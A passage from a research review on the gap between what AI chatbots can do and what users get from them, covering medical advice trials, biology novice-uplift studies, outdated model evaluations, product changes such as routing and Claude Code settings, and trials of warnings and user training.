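| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

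The second row is about 26 points lower than the first, partly because people didn't give the model enough information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

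The larger loss, at least 34 points, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were right, so their selection was hardly better than a random pick from the model's suggestions. Since wrong conditions carried no penalty, anyone who listed everything the model mentioned would have scored about 69%. A real patient couldn't use such a list to decide what to do next, because two thirds of it would be wrong.

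To test how much the results depended on the person asking, the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. The simulated patient named a relevant condition 61% of the time. The result suggests that a more skilful questioner could have got much more useful information from the same chatbots, although the simulated patient probably also had more medical knowledge than its instructions allowed it to show. Its score was still far below the 95% that the models achieved when given the whole scenario at once.

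All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and explain their suggestions more clearly. Bean and colleagues leave open whether such improvements would help users or only widen the gap. The licensing-exam questions they tried did not help predict whether users would benefit. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on related exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

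The 95% is also a generous estimate of what a patient could get from a model, because a real patient has no doctor-written summary to give it. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) recorded the questions that 73 skin cancer patients asked while practising dressing a wound with the help of a voice assistant, which a researcher was secretly operating. Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 42% depended on something the assistant couldn't know from the instructions, such as what the patient was holding ("Is this the tape?"). When the researchers put the questions to seven language models, adding the full procedure and a clinical handout lowered the average error rate only from 68% to 55%. Some of what looks like unused capability is therefore missing information, which patients have no reason to provide if they assume the assistant can see what they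 are holding.

### The capability overhang

OpenAI uses the term *capability overhang* for the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) estimates the gap from reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while it works out an answer. Among subscribers to the same plan, ChatGPT Plus, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The difference per message was almost threefold, so heavy users must also have sent more messages. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning, two of the more advanced features.

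OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranks business customers by output tokens per active user. In June, firms in the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Part of the increase probably reflects the spread of agents, which write far more per task than chatbots do. OpenAI's agent Codex already produced 64% of business customers' combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT. These ratios between firms aren't directly comparable with the sevenfold figure, which compared individuals and counted only reasoning.

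In *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, the German technology site heise online objected that the January report's figures show how much people use ChatGPT and can't establish that productivity rose, let alone that ChatGPT caused the rise. The 19% who never used data analysis may have no data to analyse. OpenAI would also be the main beneficiary if everyone used its products more.

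The last objection is a reason to examine the figures closely, not to dismiss them, and doing so supports the first two objections. OpenAI reports that workers who use more advanced features say they save more time, but people whose work suits the tools would both use them more and save more time. Using more tokens also doesn't necessarily mean using the tools better. For instance, OpenAI's changes to the ARC-AGI-3 setup raised the score while cutting output tokens, so a customer who made a similar improvement would appear in these statistics to have fallen behind.

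The ratio also doesn't match the definition, because it compares users with each other rather than comparing their use with what the tools can do. If every subscriber used twice as much reasoning, the ratio would still be seven. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its proxy doesn't measure the limit of what the tools can do.

The data establish that people with the same access use it very differently. But the data can't distinguish users who don't need a feature from those who don't know about it or who never think of using it because of habits formed with older tools. To estimate the overhang properly, researchers could have skilled users redo a sample of tasks that ordinary users attempted with the same model, then compare the quality of the results. The medical trial comes much closer to this than the token counts do.

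### Novices with a model in biology

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Researchers concerned about biological weapons want to know whether models let untrained people do work that used to require an expert. Two studies published in February 2026 tested this by giving volunteers harmless substitute tasks. One took place in a laboratory and the other at a computer, and their results at first appear to contradict each other.

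Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone on five tasks in 39 sessions over eight weeks. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

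The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. People with models did tend to get further. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, they reached the step more often than the internet group did. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift for such people with the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence that there was none.

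*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%, a 3.4-fold increase. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

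This study was only partly randomised. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds were randomly assigned to work with or without models, but the other ten, who did most of the written questions, alternated between the two. This probably doesn't explain the difference in results, which is large. On the one test where models didn't help, both groups had received the central research paper, which suggests that models helped on the other tests partly by finding the right information.

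Both results can be true, because a model can help a great deal with a problem on a screen but much less with work that also requires manual skill. *Human uplift* also covers both the quality of the model's advice and the person's ability to obtain and apply it. Zhang and colleagues could separate the two because they also ran the models without novices.

On most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than novices who had models to help them. On two of the multiple-choice tests, a model alone scored 49% and 61%, while assisted novices scored 25% and 42%. They would have done better by submitting the model's answers unchanged. Of the novices, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, but few could judge the subject well enough to tell which answer was right. When they felt completely certain,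 they were right only about 45% of the time.

Some of the gap exists because the comparison uses whichever model did best on each test, which the novices couldn't have known in advance. The gap also reversed on one test, the biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This exception may not mean much, because a few participants had found some of the questions online, but it shows that a person and a model together can sometimes score higher than the model alone.

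The laboratory trial had no such comparison, because a chatbot can't do the physical work by itself. But there were signs that participants left capability unused. The models could interpret photographs, yet 40% of the participants who had access to them never uploaded one. However, on the one task where the researchers could check, neither people who used the models more nor those who uploaded more pictures were clearly more successful. This is weak evidence against the idea that novices only needed to use the models more, but it doesn't show whether using them better would have helped.

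Bad advice was also part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. For one task, the original analysis had judged that 56 of the 60 people who got started had made the right choices on paper. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the hands-on part from about 21% to as much as 41%. The models had frequently given wrong advice, and novices couldn't recognise it. Lack of manual skill therefore explains less of the disappointing result than it first seemed.

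Newer evidence from novices is thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned a dangerous project on paper with help from either the company's new model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection concludes that neither offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support so firm a conclusion, because the sample was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and comparing two models doesn't show how much either adds to an internet search.

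### Ignorance as an accidental barrier

These studies suggest an argument that biosecurity researchers make in various forms. A model may be able to contribute to something dangerous, but only if the user asks in the right way, supplies the right details and recognises a wrong answer. Most people can't do all that, so the real danger is smaller than the model's test scores suggest, and users' ignorance is an unintended barrier to misuse.

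This seems right as a description of novices in 2025. It also means that hidden limits obstruct misuse, because a person may not find what the model can do and may trust it where it is wrong. Scale AI, the company behind the computer-based study, makes the related point that a model's capability alone doesn't determine risk. But relying on this barrier is a problem, because it may not last and may not stop the people who pose the greatest risk.

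Somebody has to discover a good method only once. A skilled person can write it down, or build it into software that others use without understanding it. Suppose that 100 people attempt some task and normally have a 5% chance of success. Two of them know a way of using a model that raises their chance to 55%. The average is then 6%, and no trial of realistic size would notice the difference. If the two pass their method on to everyone else, the average becomes 55% without any change to the model. A trial that takes an average over beginners can therefore miss a capability that is one forum post away from being common. (Some methods will spread less easily than this, because they depend on judgement that instructions can't convey.)

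Newer models also require less prompting skill. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes that misled participants in the laboratory trial, and they handle badly written requests much better. This is the most serious objection to relying on the barrier, because it can fall even if users learn nothing. An improvement that helps a patient who describes only half of their symptoms would also help a novice who intends harm. The reanalysis tested the models' advice but no new participants, so the larger uplift it predicts has not been measured.

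*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic found among Claude users. All five involved scientists, so a study of novices leaves out people who already use these models for sensitive work. Five cases are too few to establish who is most dangerous, especially as a company may notice an expert's technical questions more easily than a beginner's vague ones. A well-funded group that worked on elicitation for months could get even more out of a model.

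Most participants in the laboratory trial failed at the practical work whether or not they had a model, so inexperience may offer a second line of defence. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on it. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which people can acquire. Hong and colleagues' results give this some support, because more than half of the participants without a model learned one task that experts had expected to be hard for beginners. But nearly all of them failed to complete the full sequence. Inexperience therefore stopped most people within the trial's eight weeks, but it is a poor basis for security because a determined person can take longer.

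### Why a risk assessment needs two kinds of test

Developers can assess how dangerous a model is by watching novices use it or by having experts get as much out of it as they can. These methods measure different things, so neither result can replace the other.

In a novice trial, each person i finds some way of using the model, e_i, and succeeds with probability s_i(e_i). The trial estimates

uplift = average of s_i(e_i) − average success without the model.

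Testing a model with a particular group of people measures what they get from it at that time. An expert-elicited test reports the best success rate that the experts can achieve with any method, which is a lower bound on what somebody could get from the model.

METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the laboratory trial, also notes that a trial with people measures a model's capability and its users' skill together. Such a trial may therefore underestimate what users could do once they have had time to learn or other companies have built tools around the model, so METR concludes that these trials can't be the sole basis for assessing risk. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

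Tests without novices give a very different impression. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave models software tools and tested them on three biology tasks. Every model beat the median human expert on all three. The laboratory trial shows why this result doesn't mean that novices with a model would be as capable as experts.

An expert test is reassuring only if the experts are at least as good at getting dangerous help from a model as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares a team of 100 full-time contractors with the likely number of terrorists acting alone. The team is larger and probably more skilled, so if it can't get dangerous help from a model, lone attackers probably can't either. When someone publishes a better method, the team can adopt it too, but must then repeat the test. The comparison doesn't work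 for a model that anyone can download, because no team is more capable than all the researchers in the world who might later improve on it.

The two results can be combined in four ways.

| | Novices gain little | Novices gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts draw out little** | The risk is probably low for now, if the experts tried hard enough | The expert test missed something and needs repeating |
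| **Experts draw out a lot** | The risk depends on how many skilled people would misuse the model and how quickly their methods spread | The risk is already widespread |

For laboratory work with 2025 models, the evidence best fits the lower left cell, but it comes from different tasks, and no published trial has tested skilled people in the laboratory. METR calls for studies of expert teams but expects these studies to be much harder to run, because it is hard to recruit experts and to define success at something new.

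Even with both tests, a developer can't yet estimate harm, which also depends on how many people would try and what other obstacles they would face. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double. Their forecast is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it shows that informed people don't expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift.

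### If capabilities become easier to find

Most people who overlook what a model can do use it for harmless reasons. A chatbot that asks a patient about other symptoms, or suggests a photograph when a description is unclear, would make use of some of the capability that went unused in the medical trial. But an interface that helps everyone use more of the model's capability also helps the few who want to cause harm.

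In the example of the 100 people, suppose a redesigned product with the same model leads 20 of them to the effective method instead of two. Average success rises from 6% to 15%, while an expert test would have given 55% both before and after. A developer who had relied on the old novice trial would now be using a figure that is much too low, whereas the expert test would have shown in advance how far average success could rise. Changes to an interface, a tool or the default settings can therefore be a reason to reassess misuse risk even when the model stays the same.

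Showing users where a model is unreliable raises a similar problem. Warnings that would have stopped a bookkeeper from paying a wrong total would also have shown some of the laboratory participants that they shouldn't trust the model's plan.

Some improvements in discoverability would aid misuse more than others. A menu showing that a chatbot can total an invoice doesn't help someone with dangerous plans in biology. General habits, such as uploading photographs or asking a model to criticise its own answer, are useful in any subject, and so is a model that can work out what a vague request needs. Beginners gain the most from these, because skilled users mostly know them already. Better discoverability would therefore weaken the barrier to misuse among beginners, the group it has held back most.

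One response would be to deliberately keep dangerous capabilities hard to find. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer to a dangerous request may deter people better than a refusal, which is easy to recognise and prompts them to try another way. In their study, 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of having had difficulty with safeguards, so refusals had little effect. But this approach would give students and vaccine researchers the same wrong answers as attackers, and those answers would look exactly like right ones. Every honest user in biology would then have a reason to distrust correct answers too. Experts would also be the most likely to recognise that an answer was wrong.

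Keeping a whole product obscure would be worse, since it would deprive millions of people of useful help while barely slowing those who already know how to use it. A safeguard that checks what a request is for, or who is making it, can at least target dangerous uses, and it keeps working as users become more skilled. METR estimates that the filters companies now use against requests about biological and other weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. It advises companies to have such safeguards ready before a trial shows that novices have begun to benefit.

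## How public claims about limits go out of date

A user who can't see a model's limits in the interface could read about them instead. Researchers publish thousands of tests of language models a year, and developers publish their own when they release a model. But much of this evidence is about older models than the one the user has, and it often lacks the details needed to tell whether it still applies.

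### The models that researchers test

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the models tested in research papers trail the best models available. They used a DeepSeek model to sort 112,303 papers, most of them published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 18,574 that evaluated language models, many of them in medicine. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the best one available at the time of the test.

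The median paper tested a model that was 10.45 points behind the best one available on the Epoch Capabilities Index. About 17% of papers tested the best model available, while a quarter tested models at least 16.7 points behind. The gap grew by about 4 points a year, as the best models improved by about 12.5 points a year and the tested models improved about two thirds as fast.

The most rigorous studies can be the most out of date. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between a model's release and the publication of a medical paper about it. This was almost a year and a half longer for randomised trials than for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal. The Oxford-led trial of medical advice appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2024.

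### What ten points means

The index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and combines scores from 41 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting this formula to all the known scores at once makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

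The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, and only the differences between them are meaningful. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's results on two mathematics tests show what a difference in score can mean for performance.

| Model | Index | Mock competition papers (OTIS Mock AIME) | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
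| Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning (August 2025) | 140.6 | 69% | 7% |
| GPT-5 at medium effort (August 2025) | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

The first ten points or so raised the score on the competition papers by 62 percentage points and on FrontierMath by only 6. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 92% on a set of primary-school word problems in March 2023, so another ten points could have raised that score only slightly. A gap of ten points therefore doesn't show how wrong a paper is about any particular task, and is easier to interpret as time. Epoch AI found that the best models gained 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate 10.45 points is about nine months.

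### What the papers leave out

Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, and few of those gave the details a reader would need.

| Detail | Share of full texts that give it |
|---|---|
| When the researchers tested the model | 18.4% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that have it | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
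| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

The reasoning setting can matter more than the choice of model. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36% of the mock competition problems without reasoning and 78% with it. The 10.45 points don't include such differences, because the audit gave each model a single index score regardless of the settings a paper had used.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts also drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. The DeepSeek model's own count was about 42%, but it missed about a quarter of the general claims that human coders found in a sample, so Gringras and Salahshoor corrected for that. A general claim may be justified if a paper tested many strong models, but the audit didn't separate those papers from ones that tested a single weak model.

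The missing dates make the size of the gap uncertain. When a paper gave no date, the audit assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and had tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because researchers who record the date also choose better models, or because the assumed delay is too short. Assuming a delay of a year instead of 180 days lowers the overall median to 3.83.

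This uncertainty matters less to a reader than it seems. The median is 14.84 points with an assumed delay of zero, which roughly measures the gap on the day of publication. A longer delay between testing and publication would mean that researchers had chosen more up-to-date models, but the reader would still get the results just as late.

### From a weak test to a belief

Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical 2026 study in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on clinical diagnosis. They give it no worked examples, tools or web search, and it does badly. Their abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor reads the headline and the abstract and decides that a chatbot can't help with diagnoses. The researchers' result is real and the doctor's conclusion is reasonable given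 the abstract, but the abstract's conclusion and the headline both leave out which model was tested and how.

The doctor may now never try a newer model, even though such beliefs can become outdated quickly. GPT-4o mini solved 7% of the mock competition problems in Epoch AI's data, and GPT-5 mini, released 13 months later, solved 87% at high effort. The doctor's story is only an illustration, because the audit didn't trace any real claim from a paper to a reader.

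A finding from a test of an old model may still hold. The best models of 2026 might fail the same diagnostic test, but someone would have to repeat it to find out. A finding about people, such as patients leaving out symptoms, may also still be true when they use newer models. For someone whose free plan provides a weak model, a test of a weak model can be more relevant than a test of the best one.

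The audit found no clear difference in strength between the models tested in discouraging papers and those tested in encouraging ones. Discouraging results probably still go out of date faster. If a model could do a task in 2024, its successors usually can too, but a failure in 2024 is weak evidence that they can't. Encouraging results can mislead a school that reads that "AI shows promise in tutoring" and then buys a product that runs on a cheaper model than the one in the study.

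### Why a user's own experience ages

People who rely on their own experience have a similar problem, because a chatbot can change while its name and text box stay the same.

One such change was to *routing*, where the product decides which model answers each question. ChatGPT used to send some free users' questions to a slower reasoning model automatically. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was ending this on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, became the default for those users. The Decoder reported that the change affected hundreds of millions of users and pointed out that most people don't want to wait minutes for an answer.

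Suppose a router sends the hardest fifth of a bookkeeper's invoices to a reasoning model, which gets 2% of them wrong, and the rest to a fast model, which gets 1% of them wrong. The bookkeeper gets an average of 1.2 wrong totals per 100 invoices. If the fast model takes over the hard invoices too and gets 15% of them wrong, the average rises to 3.8, even though the screen may look the same.

Companies also replace and retire models. In May 2026, OpenAI began giving all ChatGPT users a new default, GPT-5.5 Instant. Paying users could keep the old one, GPT-5.3 Instant, for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Plus and Pro subscribers got some of the new personalisation first, so a tip from a colleague on a different plan might not work, even on the same day.

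Each time the model is replaced, a user's own record becomes weaker evidence. If a user has seen a hundred correct totals but the model changed after the first ninety, the upper bound on the current version's failure rate is 26% instead of 3%. Someone who totals a dozen invoices a month, with a model that changes every three months, can never get that bound below about 8%. The older totals are still some evidence, because a new version is usually at least as good, but the user has to trust that it is.

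### Seven weeks of Claude Code

The best-documented case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the spring of 2026, users complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort went from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Users found the product less intelligent |
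| 26 March to 10 April | Once a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn | The model forgot why it had done things and repeated itself |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited the length of the model's messages | Scores fell by 3% on one of Anthropic's tests |

The users were right that something had changed, but they had little chance of working out what. The changes reached different people at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and the company took more than a week to find the cause of the bug.

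The models hadn't changed. Other companies' software reaches them through a separate interface, which the problems did not affect. A researcher who tested Claude Opus 4.6 through that interface in early April could have published results that were accurate for it but overstated how well the same model performed in Claude Code.

Only the bug was an accident, and the change in effort was not a secret. Anthropic explained it in a message inside the product and then made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. Some may have preferred the faster answers. Still, the case suggests that telling people about a setting is often not enough to make them change it. (Anthropic's account gives no figure for how much the first two changes hurt users' work.)

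### What developers disclose

When developers release a new model, they often publish a *system card* that describes how they tested its abilities and risks. A user might hope to find the model's limits there.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Most published test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much a high score reflects answers the model had already seen. Epoch AI also warns that developers may publish only their best scores, and runs its own tests partly for that reason.

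Even a complete system card would be of limited use to the bookkeeper. It can show that a new model reads images better than the last one, which is a good reason to retry a task that used to fail, but it can't give the error rate for photographed invoices on a particular plan unless somebody has tested that. It also describes the model at release, so the card for Opus 4.6, which came out in February, could not have covered the changes to Claude Code in March and April.

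Some of the index's indicators cover information that would help here, including a log of changes to the model, a policy for naming and retiring versions, and the standing instructions that a product gives the model. Another covers whether the company serves customers a compressed version, which is cheaper to run but may be less accurate. None of the 100 indicators covers how often a product fails at everyday tasks, so even a company with a perfect score could leave its users without that information.

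The average company score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop came from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got the lowest scores, 14 each. Most companies that were in both editions also lost points (OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29), but the stricter criteria affected their scores too. Disclosure also declined, as some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed.

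The fall is also weak evidence that users now know less about limits, since 34 of the indicators concern things like training data and energy use. Differences between companies are more informative. The top three, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose chatbots the public uses, are in a middle group that averaged 36.

### A checklist for researchers

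Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, to make papers easier to interpret. Researchers would report the exact version of the model, how and when they used it, and why they chose it over others in its family. The checklist also covers the settings, including reasoning, tools, scaffolds and prompts, as well as the number of runs and whether the conclusions match the evidence.

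Under one proposal, journals would reject any paper that omits one of three items: the exact version of the model, whether reasoning was on (if the model has it), and whether the paper's claim is about the best models available, the models people commonly use, or models at one price level. One study of diagnosis, for example, could meet this requirement in two sentences: "We tested GPT-4o mini, version of 18 July 2024, which has no reasoning mode. Our results apply to small, low-cost models and not to the best models available in 2026."

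The three requirements don't include the date of the test, even though the audit had to guess it for most papers. A separate specification of the same checklist instead bases rejection on the version and the date, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two. Requiring the date as well would add a few words to each paper and spare readers the same guesswork.

Nobody has tested whether the checklist changes what readers believe. Journals do seem able to get authors to report the simplest details. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals, in which 97% named the model version but only 6% reported whether the model had web access. But a doctor who sees only a headline won't read the methods section. The checklist item on the kind of claim is the most likely to reach that doctor, because it could change the wording of the abstract that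 a journalist works from.

Gringras and Salahshoor offer a web tool that takes a published paper's identifier and estimates how far the paper's model was behind the best one at the time. If the gap is large, the doctor has reason to try the current chatbot on some cases with known diagnoses before accepting the headline.

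## Ways of showing limits to users and what trials found

Researchers have tried many ways of helping people see where a model fails, from one-line warnings to a two-hour class. A good method makes people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones. A trial that measures only how often people accept wrong answers can make a harmful method look successful.

Suppose a chatbot totals 100 invoices and gets 90 right. Accepting a right total saves the bookkeeper $1 of work, accepting a wrong one costs $5, and setting a total aside saves and costs nothing.

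| | Right totals accepted | Wrong totals accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | +$36 |
| A warning that lowers all acceptance by a third | 54 of 90 | 6 of 10 | +$24 |
| A signal that exposes most of the wrong totals | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 | +$66 |

The warning cuts overreliance by a third but still leaves the bookkeeper $12 worse off, because it lowers their acceptance of correct totals as much as incorrect ones. Accepting fewer totals overall would help only if a wrong total cost more than $9, and in that case the bookkeeper should not use the chatbot for invoices at all.

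### Warnings

A general warning is meant to make people doubtful enough to check a model's answers. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses for three written cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

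The paper's title overstates the evidence against the notice. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students rarely followed ChatGPT even without a warning, which left little for the notice to reduce. Because the researchers made every case ambiguous, the trial can't show whether the notice affected overreliance or underreliance.

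*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the German research centre TRR 318, describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Telling people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to chatbots that companies and public bodies offer. It concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy and have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, by Spearing and colleagues, a warning lowered people's trust in AI as a source but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Someone can believe that chatbots make mistakes and still not suspect that the answer they are reading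 is wrong. An organisation may also undo its warning by advertising the chatbot as reliable.

### Lessons about AI

Training is meant to teach people how models work and fail before they rely on one. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also covered how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely. For each of eight maths puzzles, the students then decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong half the time.

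| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 19.1% | 55.9% |
| Longer text | 36.8% | 48.7% |

Across both groups, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The longer text clearly increased underreliance (p = 0.025). Overreliance fell by 7 points, which could easily be due to chance. These results fit quite well with the idea that the text simply made students warier of everything. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because overreliance should then have fallen too, but the trial was too small to distinguish a fall of 7 points from one of 18. The researchers also excluded five students who skimmed the longer text, which removed careless readers from only one group.

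Students rejected wrong answers 69 times but then solved the puzzle only 22 times.

A longer course with practice looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. These 76 learned how models fail and practised predicting whether a request would work, judging the reply and trying again. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of the requests left out important information.

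Workshop pupils used 51.5% of the incomplete requests, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also used slightly fewer of the good requests (74% against 79%), but that difference may be due to chance. Their final marks were modestly higher.

A good measure should produce this selective pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, 27 workshop pupils missed the test, and the workshop's effect on incomplete requests did not differ significantly from its effect on good ones. The study also didn't count how many wrong answers pupils accepted. Still, the results suggest that practice in judging answers teaches more than reading about mistakes, which fits the earlier result that a video about how a writing assistant works didn't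 help people catch its errors.

### Telling users what the system can do

A system can also describe its abilities during the conversation. In *Transparent Conversational Agents*, Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025) recruited 56 people to find recipes by talking to an assistant three times, and analysed the results of 52. The basic version just asked users to repeat anything it failed to understand. The other version explained what it had understood and gave relevant tips. For instance, if someone added three ingredients one at a time, it mentioned that they could name several at once.

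People who used the more communicative version spoke in longer sentences (5.6 words on average, against 4.8), but they didn't end up with a clearly better picture of the assistant. After each conversation, participants judged whether the assistant had each of six abilities, two of which it lacked. On a scale from −6 to 6, their scores improved about equally with experience, from 2.7 to 3.7 in the group using the basic version and from 2.4 to 3.7 in the group using the more communicative one.

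With 26 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The tips also appeared only when something went wrong or took too long, so many participants may never have heard about the abilities on the questionnaire. When asked about abilities the assistant lacked, participants most often answered "I do not know", and those who had tried one without success didn't always conclude that it was missing. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' proposal to list missing features as well as available ones. The study didn't measure reliance, so it can't show whether the tips would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers.

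### "I'm not sure, but…"

A warning inside an answer is harder to ignore than a notice below it. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some of them, some answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). All participants could look up other sources.

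| Participants' accuracy | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| When the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

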